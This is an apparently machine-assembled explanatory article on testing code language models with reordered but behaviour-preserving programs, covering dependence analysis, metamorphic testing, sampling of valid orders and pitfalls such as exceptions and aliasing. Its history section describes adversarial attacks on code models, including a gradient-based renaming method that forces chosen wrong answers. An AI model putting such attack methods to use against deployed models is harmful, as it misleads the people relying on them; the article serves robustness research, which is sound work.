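# Testing language models' understanding of code with reordered programs that behave the same

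## What it means to test a code model by reordering a program

A code model is a neural network that takes in source code and answers a question about it, labels it or continues it. One way to check whether such a model follows what a program does is to change the order of parts whose order makes no difference, and then ask the same question again. Take three lines of Python:

```python
width = 3
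height = 5
print(width - height)
```

The program prints −2. Swapping its first two lines doesn't change the output, but the third line has to stay last because it uses both values. Asked what the program prints, a model that works out the values will answer −2 for either order. A model that subtracts the second number in the text from the first will also answer −2 for the version above, but it will answer 2 after the swap, so only the reordered version distinguishes the two models.

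A semantics-preserving reordering changes the order of statements, operands or definitions in a program but keeps its semantics, meaning what it does when it runs, the same on every input in a stated range. If a model answers correctly for the original program but incorrectly for the reordered one, the reordered program is an adversarial example. This term comes from image recognition and needs some adjustment to fit code.

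### How a program reaches the model

A Python interpreter gets the same result from both versions. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, works from the text itself. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short pieces such as `width`, `=` and `3`, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. That number selects a row in a matrix, and the network computes with that row, which is called the token's embedding (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019, *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*). Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use each token's position. Both versions of the three-line program contain the same tokens, but with a tokeniser that keeps words whole and counts line breaks, the first `width` is token one in one version and token five in the other. The model therefore gets two different inputs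 with nothing in them to mark them as equivalent, so any agreement between its answers has to come from what it learned in training.

Some code models take in more structure than this. The network code2vec, which proposes names for Java methods, represents a method as a set of paths through its abstract syntax tree (the tree of its grammatical structure). According to *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020), swapping two independent statements keeps every node of that tree and only reorders two subtrees. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, make the wider point that a rewrite can change the information one detector uses without changing another detector's representation. The same swap may therefore affect one model's representation of a program much more than another's.

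### What counts as the same answer

Researchers put many kinds of question to code models, and each needs its own idea of an unchanged answer.

- Output prediction: the model states what a program prints or returns for a given input. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) also covers exceptions, the errors that interrupt a run. The same answer is the same value or the same exception, and running the program settles which one is right.
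- Fault localisation: the model points to the statement that contains a bug. After a reordering the faulty statement may have a new line number, so the tester has to follow the statement to its new place before comparing answers.
- Vulnerability detection: the model labels a piece of code as containing a security weakness or not, and the label should stay. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, count a change only when the top-scoring label is no longer the true one. A drop in the model's confidence is not enough.
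- Clone detection: the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same job. Duan and colleagues alter the first piece and leave the second alone. Since the altered piece still does the same job, the verdict should hold for pairs that match and for pairs that do not.
- Summarisation: the model describes the code in a sentence. Two summaries can share a meaning and hardly a word, so there is no exact comparison to make.
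- Equivalence judging: the model decides whether two programs behave alike. Here the reordering supplies the question. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), a swap of two data-independent statements makes an equivalent pair and a swap of two dependent ones makes a pair that may differ. The reordered program should get the verdict that an exact copy of the original would get, "equivalent", but only when the swap was harmless.

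Summarisation is the hardest task to judge. Duan and colleagues compare the model's summary with a reference summary using BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words the two share. They count an attack as successful if the score falls to zero, and they exclude programs whose summaries scored zero before any change. This rule is easy to apply and makes their results comparable with earlier work, but a good summary can also score zero if its wording differs from the reference. A successful attack on a summariser is therefore weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a wrong output value.

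Giving the same yes-or-no label after reordering is only weak evidence that a model understands the code, since a detector that answers "no vulnerability" to everything will pass every reordering test. The older literature mostly tests labels. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024 and found clone detection and method naming in 29% each and vulnerability detection in 13.5%. Its list of tasks does not include output prediction.

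### Adversarial examples without pixels

An image is an array of numbers, so an attacker can change each pixel slightly and measure the distance between the new image x′ and the original x. This distance must usually stay within a small bound, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A person sees the same picture, but the classifier gives it a different label.

Code has no such scale. There is nothing slightly more than `width`, and, as Yefet and colleagues observe, every change to a program is perceptible. Nor does a small edit guarantee a small effect. Turning the minus sign of the example into a plus changes one character and moves the output from −2 to 8, while two fifty-line functions can often trade places in a file with no effect on what the program does. For code, then, the bound on distance gives way to a condition on behaviour. Write M for the model, P for the program and y for the right answer, with M(P)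 = y. A program P′ is an adversarial example if

P′(i) = P(i) for every input i in the stated range, and M(P′) ≠ y.

For fault localisation, y has to move with the faulty statement. The definition above is the non-targeted form. In the targeted form, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer in advance and requires M(P′) to equal it. The definition does not require an attacker, so a random swap that turns a right answer wrong also qualifies. Duan and colleagues describe their aim as controlled robustness testing and improvement.

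Checking that a change preserves a program's behaviour is harder than measuring a distance, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) therefore tries to design each change so that it preserves behaviour. It also requires the result to look plausible to a developer, as the counterpart of an invisible change to an image. Duan and colleagues work mostly with isolated snippets that cannot be run, and they do not claim formal equivalence.

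### Testing without an answer key

Comparing a model's answers on two versions of a program is a form of metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers devised for ordinary programs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from the problem that testers often can't tell whether an output is right. If a program reports the shortest path through a large graph, checking that no shorter path exists is about as hard as finding the path. But in an undirected graph the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program contains an error. In general, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect.

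One of their examples is itself a reordering. A program solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. If the tester exchanges two equations (two rows of A and the matching entries of b), the solution should stay exactly the same. They give a faulty program that handles this system correctly:

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1
2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1
3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ = 1

The program returns (0, 0, ⅓), which satisfies all three equations, so substituting the answer back does not reveal the fault. They report that after swapping the second and third equations, the program's output is that no solution exists. The fault was in how the program chose the next row to work with, and it did not affect the answer when the equations were in their original order.

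If the tester exchanges two columns of A instead, the corresponding two entries of the solution should trade places. Fault localisation is like exchanging columns, because the correct line number changes when the faulty statement moves. Output prediction is like exchanging rows, because the correct output stays the same.

For code models, the recipe removes the need to label anything by hand. Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, required a model to behave similarly on the original and the altered program, and said their main difficulty was how to measure "similarly". But a model passes this test even if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions. When the answers differ and only one can be right, the test shows that at least one is wrong but not which. Without an answer key, a tester can thus measure the flip rate, the share of all inputs whose answer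 changes for better or worse. To call a reordered program an adversarial example, the tester must also know that the model's answer to the original program was right.

### Operands, statements, definitions

Code can be reordered at several scales. The smallest is the operands of an expression, where `a + b` becomes `b + a`. The next is whole statements, as in the opening example. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that one graph of how data flows through a program usually permits several statement orders. It swaps statements only within a basic block, a stretch of code that always runs straight through from top to bottom. The largest scale is functions, classes and methods, which change places within a file. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) does this throughout whole software projects, moving the definitions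 while every other top-level statement stays fixed. At each scale, some swaps break the program because one part needs what another part produces.

Many papers also describe as a "swap" something that does more than change an order. Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *NatGen*, exchange the two branches of a conditional in a search function:

```c
if (arr[mid] == key) { return mid; } else { high = mid + 1; }
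if (arr[mid] != key) { high = mid + 1; } else { return mid; }
```

The second line behaves like the first only because `==` has become `!=`. Their operand swap also reverses the operator, turning `low <= high` into `high >= low`. Swapping a function's parameters requires a compensating edit too, because the arguments in every call must also be swapped. If a model fails on the second line above, the cause may be the new order or the negated condition, and the test cannot show which. A plain reordering moves the parts of a program without changing them.

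Xu and colleagues make the same distinction in their catalogue of 51 behaviour-preserving changes. They class `a + b` to `b + a` as reordering, but `a < b` to `b > a` as replacement because the operator changes too. Only 4 of the 51 changes are reorderings, while 35 are replacements and 12 insert or delete redundant code. Other authors are less strict. Asgari and colleagues, for example, put both operand changes under "swap operands" and distinguish them as symmetric and asymmetric, so a figure for operand swaps in this literature may not measure the effect of reordering alone.

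### Where the method came from

In May 2019 Quiring and colleagues attacked two systems that identify a program's author from its style. They chained together changes to loops, data types, input and output calls, and names, which cut the systems' accuracy on code by 204 programmers from over 88% to 1%. In August Rabin and colleagues listed five changes for testing code models. One was permuting statements, and the others were renaming variables, exchanging loop types, inverting true and false, and rewriting switch statements. In their preliminary trial, code2vec named a prime-checking method `isPrime` when the method used a `for` loop and `skip` when it used a `while` loop. No one change worked substantially better than the others, but the set of examples was too small to settle that.

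The renaming attack that Yefet and colleagues published in October became a model for later work. Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce its error. They held the weights fixed and asked instead how the input should change to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. The input here is a variable name, which they write as a vector v with a 1 at that name's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. One step computes

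v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad),

where J is the model's training loss, θ its weights, c the program, y_bad the wrong answer the attacker wants and η the step size. The largest entry of v′ gives the new name. The attacker renames the variable, checks the model's answer and repeats if necessary. In one case code2vec labelled a sorting method `sort` with 98.54% probability. After the variable `array` became `ttypes`, it labelled the same method `contains` with 99.97%. Across three model designs, in Java and C#, the attack forced a chosen wrong answer up to 89% of the time and some wrong answer up to 94% of the time.

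Yefet and colleagues considered reordering independent statements but left it out for two reasons. Unlike renaming, safe reordering requires analyzing what a program does. Swapping statements is also not differentiable, so gradients can't guide the search for an order that a model gets wrong. Anyone looking for such an order has to generate orders and try them.

Renaming later became the most common change, and Asgari and colleagues found it in 86.5% of the 45 studies they reviewed. They give no comparable figure for statement reordering, which they list under four categories (trivial, control-flow, function and miscellaneous changes). Even recent work tends to combine reordering with other changes. The attack by Duan and colleagues first inserts dead code, then rewrites loops and conditionals, then reorders statements and finally renames variables, stopping as soon as the model makes an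 error. Many programs may never reach the reordering step, so we can't tell from the attack's overall success rate how much reordering contributed.

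## Which changes of order keep a program's behaviour fixed

Compiler designers needed rules for safe reordering so that they could run parts of a program at the same time, which only works if the result does not depend on which part finishes first. Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, gave conditions under which two successive portions of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. A tester can use these conditions to determine when two neighbouring statements can be swapped.

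### Bernstein's conditions

Let R(a) be the set of memory locations that a statement a reads, and W(a) the set of locations that it writes. Statements a and b can change places if these three sets are all empty:

W(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅
R(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅
W(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅

In words, neither statement writes anything that the other reads, and they don't both write to the same location. If any of the three sets is not empty, the statements have a data dependence. To see what goes wrong, suppose `x` holds 2 before each of the following pairs of lines.

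In a flow dependence, the earlier statement writes a value that the later one reads:

```python
x = 5
y = x + 1
```

Here `y` ends up as 6. After a swap it ends up as 3, because the line that computes `y` uses the old `x`.

In an antidependence, the earlier statement reads a location that the later one overwrites:

```python
y = x + 1
x = 5
```

These are the same two lines in the opposite order, so a swap takes `y` from 3 to 6.

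In an output dependence, both statements write to the same location:

```python
x = 5
x = 7
```

Any later line that reads `x` gets 7 from this order and 5 from the other.

R(a) ∩ R(b) need not be empty. *Notes on Data Dependences and Reordering Transformations* (2011), a lecture handout, explains that two statements that only read a location don't change it, so either can go first.

The conditions also apply to units larger than a line. *Interleaving, Determinate Computations, Bernstein Conditions, Precedence Graphs*, another set of course notes, defines the read set of a group of operations as the union of its members' read sets, and defines the write set in the same way. The pair `x := u + v; y := x * w` reads {u, v, x, w} and writes {x, y}. A tester can therefore treat a whole loop as one movable unit and compare its combined sets with those of its neighbour. According to the same notes,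 two activities can still give a fixed result when the conditions fail. For example, two consecutive `x = 5` lines have an output dependence, but swapping them does not change the program's behaviour.

### Control dependence and the dependence theorem

Data isn't the only thing that ties statements to an order. *Dependence Analysis and Parallelism*, a set of notes on compilers, has an example that looks like this in Python:

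```python
for d in divisors:
    if d == 0: continue
    x = x / d
```

The `if` line reads `d` and writes nothing. The line below it reads `x` and `d` and writes `x`. All three of Bernstein's conditions hold, yet swapping the lines would make the program divide by zero in a case where the original skips the division. The second line has a control dependence on the first, meaning that the first determines whether the second runs. Statements such as `return` and `break` also create control dependences, since they affect whether the lines after them run.

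A reordering transformation changes the order of execution without adding or removing executions of any statement. It preserves a dependence if the two statements involved still run in the same relative order. Compiler textbooks use both kinds of dependence to prove that a program keeps its meaning under any reordering transformation that preserves all of its dependences. This result is called the fundamental theorem of dependence. Here, keeping its meaning requires only that the program produce the same output values in the same order when given the same inputs.

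The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a reordering preserves every dependence but some output changes. Take the first statement in the new order that reads a value different from the one it read in the original program, and call the location of that value M. Every statement that ran before this one read the right values, so it also wrote the right values. M can then hold a wrong value only because the wrong write reached it last, and there are three ways for that to happen:

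- A write to M that used to come before the read now comes after it, which breaks a flow dependence.
- A write to M that used to come after the read now comes before it, which breaks an antidependence.
- Two writes to M that both came before the read have changed places, which breaks an output dependence.

Each contradicts the assumption that the reordering preserved every dependence. *Dependence Analysis and Parallelism* starts the argument from the first output statement that produces a wrong value, so it misses the case where an earlier statement computed a wrong value and passed it on. Starting from the first read that returns a wrong value covers that case.

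The order of statements in a program is partly necessary and partly arbitrary. A program dependence graph, whose nodes are statements and whose arrows are dependences, keeps only the necessary part. Ito (2018) notes in *Semantical Equivalence of the Control Flow Graph and the Program Dependence Graph* that such a graph can execute in more than one way because it leaves out the artificial order of a sequential program. He identifies a class of graphs for which every execution ends in the same final state, and the class includes the graph of every well-structured program. Horwitz, Prins and Reps had earlier proved, in *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs*, that two programs are equivalent if their dependence graphs match node for node and arrow for arrow.

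The theorem doesn't work in reverse. Some reorderings break a dependence and still leave the meaning alone, as here:

```python
p = p + 5
q = q + 5
p, q = q, p
```

Suppose two lines of a program add the same number to two different variables, and a third line then swaps their values. The swap depends on both additions, but doing it first gives the same final result. *Dependence Analysis and Parallelism* makes this point with a loop over an array. A generator that respects every dependence will never produce the version with the swap first.

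### Generating a valid order

A program that produces reordered variants can follow the theorem directly, in five steps:

1. Parse the source code into a syntax tree and choose a block of statements to reorder.
2. For each statement, work out which locations it reads and which it writes.
3. For each pair of statements, draw an arrow from the earlier to the later one if they violate any of Bernstein's conditions or if there is a control dependence between them.
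4. Choose an order in which every arrow points forward. This is a topological order of the graph, or a valid order for short.
5. Print the statements in that order as source code.

Take a function body that measures how far the largest number in a list lies above the average:

```python
n = len(xs)
total = sum(xs)
top = max(xs)
mean = total / n
spread = top - mean
```

The read and write sets are short enough to list in full.

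| Statement | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `n = len(xs)` | xs | n |
| `total = sum(xs)` | xs | total |
| `top = max(xs)` | xs | top |
| `mean = total / n` | total, n | mean |
| `spread = top - mean` | top, mean | spread |

No statement overwrites anything, so all the dependences are flow dependences. Arrows run from `n` and `total` to `mean`, and from `top` and `mean` to `spread`. The five statements have 5! = 120 orders, and `spread` comes last in 24 of them. `mean` also has to come after both `n` and `total`, which is true of one third of the 24, so the data dependences allow 8 orders.

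The number of valid orders depends on the shape of the graph. Five statements have only one valid order if each uses the result of the one before, and 120 if none depends on another. A short function can therefore have anywhere from no reordered variants to more than anyone could run through a model.

### Drawing orders at random

When there are too many valid orders to try, a generator has to sample. The obvious method for step 4 is to list the statements not yet placed whose predecessors are already in place, pick one uniformly at random, and repeat until every statement is placed. This always gives a valid order, but it produces some orders more often than others.

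In the example, `n`, `total` and `top` are available at the start, so each comes first a third of the time. If `top` comes first, two valid orders remain, each with a probability of one sixth. If `n` comes first, three orders remain, with a combined probability of one third. The table lists the probabilities of all eight orders, leaving out `spread`, which is always last. Its third column shows what happens when `xs` is an empty list.

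| Order of the first four statements | Chance | Result on an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| n, total, top, mean (the original) | 1/12 | value error |
| total, n, top, mean | 1/12 | value error |
| n, total, mean, top | 1/12 | division error |
| total, n, mean, top | 1/12 | division error |
| n, top, total, mean | 1/6 | value error |
| total, top, n, mean | 1/6 | value error |
| top, n, total, mean | 1/6 | value error |
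| top, total, n, mean | 1/6 | value error |

A uniform sampler would give each order a chance of 1/8. The step-by-step method draws half of the orders twice as often as the rest, which can distort a measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails only on the two orders that begin with `top`. It fails on 1/4 of the valid orders, but a tester who samples step by step will measure a failure rate of about 1/3. The bias matters less if the tester only wants to know whether some order makes the model fail, because every valid order can still be drawn.

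The bias goes away if the generator weights each choice by the number of valid orders that begin with it. In the example, 3 orders begin with `n`, 3 with `total` and 2 with `top`, so the generator should pick them first with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. The same rule applies at every later step. This requires counting valid orders, which is hard in general. Valid orders are linear extensions of a partial order, and Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when a computer can check any proposed solution quickly. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and no one has found one.

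Counting linear extensions remains #P-complete even for some simple graphs. Dittmer and Pak (2020) proved this in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets* for partial orders of height two, where no three items form a chain. In code, an example would be a block where some statements compute values, others use those values, and no statement uses the results of that second group.

For short function bodies, though, exact counting is usually practical. The number of ways to finish an order depends only on which statements are already in place, so it needs to be computed only once for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n statements. This takes roughly 2ⁿ · n steps. *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets* (Kangas, Hankala and colleagues, 2016) gives this running time for exact counting before introducing faster methods for sparse graphs. For 20 statements it comes to about 21 million steps,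 which a computer can do quickly. For 60 items it is about 7 × 10¹⁹, which is far too many to run, and a source file can easily contain 60 functions to order.

Valid orders can also be sampled uniformly without counting them. One method starts from any valid order and repeatedly picks two neighbouring items at random, swapping them with probability 1/2 if neither depends on the other. After enough repetitions, every valid order is almost equally likely. Huber (2025), in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits*, makes them exactly equally likely. Alongside the swaps, his algorithm tracks the last position that each item could occupy whatever the starting order was. Once those bounds leave only one possible order, the starting order no longer affects the result. He proves that this takes at most 2.75 n³ ln n operations on average for n items, or about 2.4 million for 60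 items.

Huber's test case has the same arrows as the five-statement example. In 10,000 draws, each of the eight orders came up between 12.1% and 12.8% of the time, close to the ideal 12.5%. He then added one arrow, which in the example would run from `total` to `top`. This left five orders, each of which came up about 20% of the time.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reorders the definitions in whole projects. It describes its sampler as a randomised topological sort that picks uniformly among valid orders. The plain step-by-step version of such a sort does not pick uniformly, so whether the claim holds depends on how the sampler weights its choices.

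### Exceptions

The dependence theorem does not cover exceptions, and *Dependence Analysis and Parallelism* explicitly assumes that a reordering introduces no new ones. A tester can't make that assumption, as the last column of the table shows. On an empty list, Python's `len` and `sum` both return 0, but `max` raises a `ValueError`, so the original program stops at its third line. The two orders that put `mean` before `top` reach `total / n` first and stop with a `ZeroDivisionError`.

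If a tester asks what the program does with an empty list, the right answer for those two orders differs from the right answer for the original. A model that answers "value error" for the original and "division error" for the variant is right both times, but a tester who relies only on data dependences would mark the second answer wrong. If exceptions are part of behaviour, six orders remain, and the generator can enforce this by adding an arrow from `top` to `mean`.

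The number of arrows of this kind that a program needs depends on the stated range of inputs. For non-empty lists of numbers, all eight orders behave alike. If `xs` could be anything, each of the five lines might fail, since `len` doesn't work on a number and `sum` doesn't work on a list of words. A generator that had no type information and kept every pair of possibly failing lines in sequence could not reorder the program at all.

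Catching the exception can rule out more orders. Suppose the five lines sit inside a `try` block, and the error handler prints `n`. If `top` comes before `n`, the program raises the value error before `n` has a value, and the handler fails too. Only the three of the six orders that put `n` before `top` still behave like the original.

### Effects that variable names don't show

Step 2 of the procedure is easy to describe and hard to do well. Bernstein's sets contain memory locations, whereas the source code contains names. In Python, two names can refer to the same list, which programmers call aliasing:

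```python
b = a
a[0] = 7
total = b[0] + 1
```

The last two lines have no variable in common, but the value of `total` depends on their order. A generator that checks only for shared variable names would swap them and change what the program computes.

To be safe, an analysis must assume that two memory accesses touch the same location unless it can show that they don't. The 2011 lecture handout describes this as a duty of compilers. In *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2024) built a model whose answer can't change under safe reordering. They treat any two statements that access memory as dependent, and acknowledge that this rules out some valid orders.

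Loops show how much caution can cost. Ding (2014), in *Dependence Theory and High-level Program Transformations*, a set of course slides, gives an exercise that looks like this in Python:

```python
for i in range(10):
    a[i + 1] = f[i]
    f[i + 1] = a[i]
```

The two lines inside the loop can be swapped without changing the program's behaviour, as long as `a` and `f` are separate lists. Within one pass through the loop, the lines use `f[i]`, `a[i + 1]`, `a[i]` and `f[i + 1]`, which are four separate locations. The loop carries values only from one pass to the next, and the swap doesn't change the order of the passes. A simple analysis that compares only list names would rule out the swap, because each line writes to a list that the other reads.

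Function calls can hide reads and writes altogether. These two lines seem only to read `values`:

```python
total = sum(values)
top = max(values)
```

If `values` is a list, the calls `sum(values)` and `max(values)` can be swapped. But in Python `values` could be a generator, which produces each value only once. If `sum` runs first, it uses up all the values and `max` raises a `ValueError`. If `max` runs first, it returns the largest value and `sum` returns 0. Order can also matter for calls that draw a random number, read the clock or update a global counter. An analysis has to either look inside the called function or assume that order matters.

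Bernstein's scheme also covers input and output if the outside world counts as one location that every `print` and `input` call both reads and writes. This adds the necessary arrows between the calls. Two `print` calls then have to stay in order, and so do two `input` calls, because each `input` call takes the next line that the user types.

Published descriptions of reordering don't always mention such effects. *CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which alters benchmark code so that models can't rely on having seen it in training, describes its rule as changing the order of "two adjacent statements that do not share any variables". Taken literally, the rule allows swapping `print("a")` and `print("b")`. It also forbids harmless swaps, because statements that only read the same variable still share it. In the five-statement example, `n`, `total` and `top` all read `xs`, so they can't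 be swapped with each other. The only pair without a common variable is `top` and `mean`, and swapping them changes the error on an empty list. Rao and colleagues have a language model make the changes and then check the results, so their actual variants may be better than the rule. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) has a sounder rule, which swaps two statements only if they have no control or data dependency. In practice, its soundness depends on how many of those dependencies the program analysis detects.

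### Operands

Exchanging the operands of an expression can change a program's behaviour, depending on their type. For numbers, `a + b` equals `b + a`, but with text, `"ab" + "cd"` gives `abcd` and the reverse gives `cdab`. Pei and colleagues therefore accept a change from `a + 1` to `1 + a` only if the analysis has established that `a` isn't a string.

Decimal numbers cause a subtler problem because computers store most of them only approximately and round after every operation. Swapping two operands in an addition is safe, but regrouping three can change the result. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. If a tester asks for the exact printed output, these are different answers. Reordering separate statements that add decimal numbers to one running total can have the same effect.

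Logical operators have their own trap, short-circuit evaluation. In many languages, the computer evaluates `A and B` from left to right and skips B if A is false. Programmers use this to protect a risky operation:

```python
if xs and xs[0] > 0:
```

An empty list counts as false in Python, so the program never tries to read a missing first element. If the operands are swapped, the condition raises an index error on an empty list. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reorders conditions in hardware designs, but only in chains joined by a single operator, so `a && b && c` becomes `c && b && a`. This restriction avoids any doubt about grouping. The reordering preserves the truth value of a condition built from plain signals, but it would break the guarded Python condition above.

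Switching the two sides of an equality test can also change a program's behaviour. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* includes a rule that makes this switch for strings. In Java, `name.equals("admin")` throws an exception if `name` is null, the value that stands for "no object", but the switched version, `"admin".equals(name)`, returns false.

### Threads

Everything so far assumes that one sequence of statements runs alone. Many programs run several at once, as threads that share memory. Suppose one thread executes

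```python
data = 42
ready = True
```

while another waits until `ready` is true and then prints `data`. The two lines satisfy Bernstein's conditions, and in a program with one thread they could change places. Here a swap means that the other thread might see `ready` before `data` has its new value, and print an old one.

The original program may also be unsound. *Analysis of Multithreaded Programs* defines a data race as two threads accessing the same data without synchronisation when at least one of them writes, and the example fits that definition. Shasha and Snir (1988) describe how a processor orders its own instructions to respect their data dependences. In a shared-memory machine, several such sequences run at once, and the dependence arrows within one sequence don't show what another can observe between its steps. A tester who reorders threaded code therefore needs an analysis of all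 the threads together. It is simpler to exclude such code, or to avoid moving any statement that touches shared data.

### The order of definitions in Python and Java

Functions and classes can often move much more freely than statements, but how freely depends on the language. Python runs a file from top to bottom, and a function definition is itself a statement that runs. Python's *Function definitions*, a section of the language's reference manual, explains that running the definition does not execute the body, which only happens when something calls the function. So these two can stand in either order:

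```python
def area(r): return 3 * square(r)
def square(x): return x * x
```

`area` needs `square` only when it runs, and by then Python has read the whole file. The two definitions can therefore go in either order, as long as both come before the first call.

Other parts of a definition run straight away. One is a decorator, a line beginning with `@` that passes the new function through another function. Python evaluates it when the function is defined, so the decorator's own definition has to come earlier. Default arguments are another:

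```python
def base_rate(): return 0.2
def tax(x, rate=base_rate()): return x * rate
```

Python evaluates the default value once, when it executes the definition of `tax`. If the two lines are swapped, Python looks up `base_rate` before that function exists and stops with an error. For the same reason, a class that inherits from another, as in `class Circle(Shape)`, must come after the class it inherits from.

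*Schrödinger's Code Repository* draws an arrow in its dependence graph whenever a decorator, default argument, type annotation, base class or expression in a class body uses a name that another definition supplies. Python 3.14 and later versions evaluate annotations only on request, so the arrows for annotations are stricter than necessary there. The generator reorders definitions only within unbroken runs, both at the top level of a file and inside classes. No definition can move past any other kind of statement, so a function that stood above a top-level call stays above it.

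Needing a name is a flow dependence, but definitions can have the other kinds as well. If a file defines two functions with the same name, the later one replaces the earlier, so exchanging them changes which one the program uses. That is an output dependence, even if neither function mentions the other. Decorators can also have effects of their own. Web frameworks and plug-in systems often use a decorator to add each function to a list:

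```python
@register
def first(): return 1

@register
def second(): return 2
```

If two definitions each add a function to a list, and the program later calls everything on the list in turn, swapping the definitions changes the order of the calls. Neither definition uses a name that the other defines, so a graph based on names alone has no arrow between them. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* also runs each project's tests on the reordered version, which can catch such cases if the tests exercise them.

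Java is more forgiving. A Java method declaration isn't a statement that runs at a particular moment. The compiler reads the whole class before anything executes, so a method can call another that appears further down, and swapping two methods has no effect on either. Fields are different, because Java runs their initial assignments from top to bottom:

```java
static int width = 3;
static int area = width * 5;
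```

Swapping these two lines makes the compiler reject the program. A Java tester can therefore reorder methods with almost no analysis but has to treat fields like ordinary statements.

### Why generators miss some valid orders

The lack of a general procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent affects even programs that differ by a single swap. Let `q` be any program without inputs or outputs, and consider this code:

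```python
def f():
    global x
    run(q)
    x = 2

f()
x = 1
print(x)
```

The function `f` runs `q` and then sets `x` to 2. If `q` eventually stops, the code prints 1 because `x = 1` runs after `f()`, and swapping those two statements makes it print 2. If `q` never stops, both versions run forever and print nothing. The swap therefore keeps the behaviour the same exactly when `q` runs forever. A tool that could judge every swap could also tell, for any program, whether it eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it.

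The difficulty arises even without contrived programs about other programs. *How an Ancient Philosophy Problem Explains Software Dependence* points out that it is fairly easy to write a function whose possible interaction with another function depends on a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. For instance, `q` could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is false. A generator would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the two lines can be swapped.

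Undecidability rules out one method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent a correct judgement about a particular program, and most swaps that a tester would try are easy to judge. Generators deal with the hard cases by leaning to one side: whenever they can't show that two statements are independent, they keep the arrow. If the analysis follows this rule everywhere, every order it produces is valid, but it misses some valid orders. Two additions to the same integer counter are the standard example:

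```python
count += 2
count += 3
```

Each line reads and writes `count`, so the pair violates all three of Bernstein's conditions, but the counter goes up by 5 in either order. A generator can include such cases with a special rule. The 2011 lecture handout describes a family of them called reductions, in which a program repeatedly combines a running result with new values, and allows reordering if the operation is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't matter. To reorder the statements, the operation must also be commutative, as integer addition is. Joining strings is associative but not commutative, because adding `"a"` and then `"b"` gives a different text from adding `"b"` and then `"a"`.

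Another approach is to run the program and record which locations each statement reads or writes. This can reveal independence that analysis of the source code can't establish, such as when two list accesses never use the same index. But Pei and colleagues warn that recorded runs rarely cover everything a program can do, so two statements may look independent only because no run triggered the case in which they interact. In a test of code models, a missing arrow is a more serious mistake than an unnecessary one, which only reduces the number of variants. With an arrow missing, the tester may produce a variant whose right answer differs from the original's, and a model that answers it correctly will appear to have failed.

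## When a reordered program counts as a valid adversarial example

Besides missing a dependence, a tester can make a correct model look wrong by using an outdated answer key, counting a program that the model already got wrong, or mistaking random variation for an effect of order. Published definitions rule out some of these mistakes. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) requires that an adversarial example mislead a model that was right before, follow the language's syntax, and do exactly what the original program does. A test of reordering also needs a stated range of inputs, a correct answer worked out for the reordered program, and repeated runs. To draw conclusions about code that people write, the tester must also use an order that a developer might choose.

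### Equal behaviour on a stated range of inputs

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines equal behaviour in some detail. On every input, both programs must return the same value or raise the same exception, and they must have the same effects on the outside world. If one of them stops, so must the other. Consider two lines that handle a record:

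```python
save(record)
check(record)
```

Suppose a program calls `save`, which writes a record to a file, and then `check`, which does nothing except raise an error if the record is invalid. If the two calls are swapped, an invalid record still raises the same error, but the program no longer writes the record to the file first. A tester who compared only return values and errors would accept this swap, although it changes what the program does.

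If the stated range contains only valid records, the swap doesn't change the program's behaviour within that range. The question put to the model must then also be limited to valid records. A tester can't ask whether the file could ever contain an invalid record, because the answer is yes for the original and no for the variant.

### The right answer for the variant

Two programs can behave alike and still have different right answers to the same question. This function should compute an average, but its second line contains a bug:

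```python
def average(xs):
    n = len(xs) + 1
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / n
```

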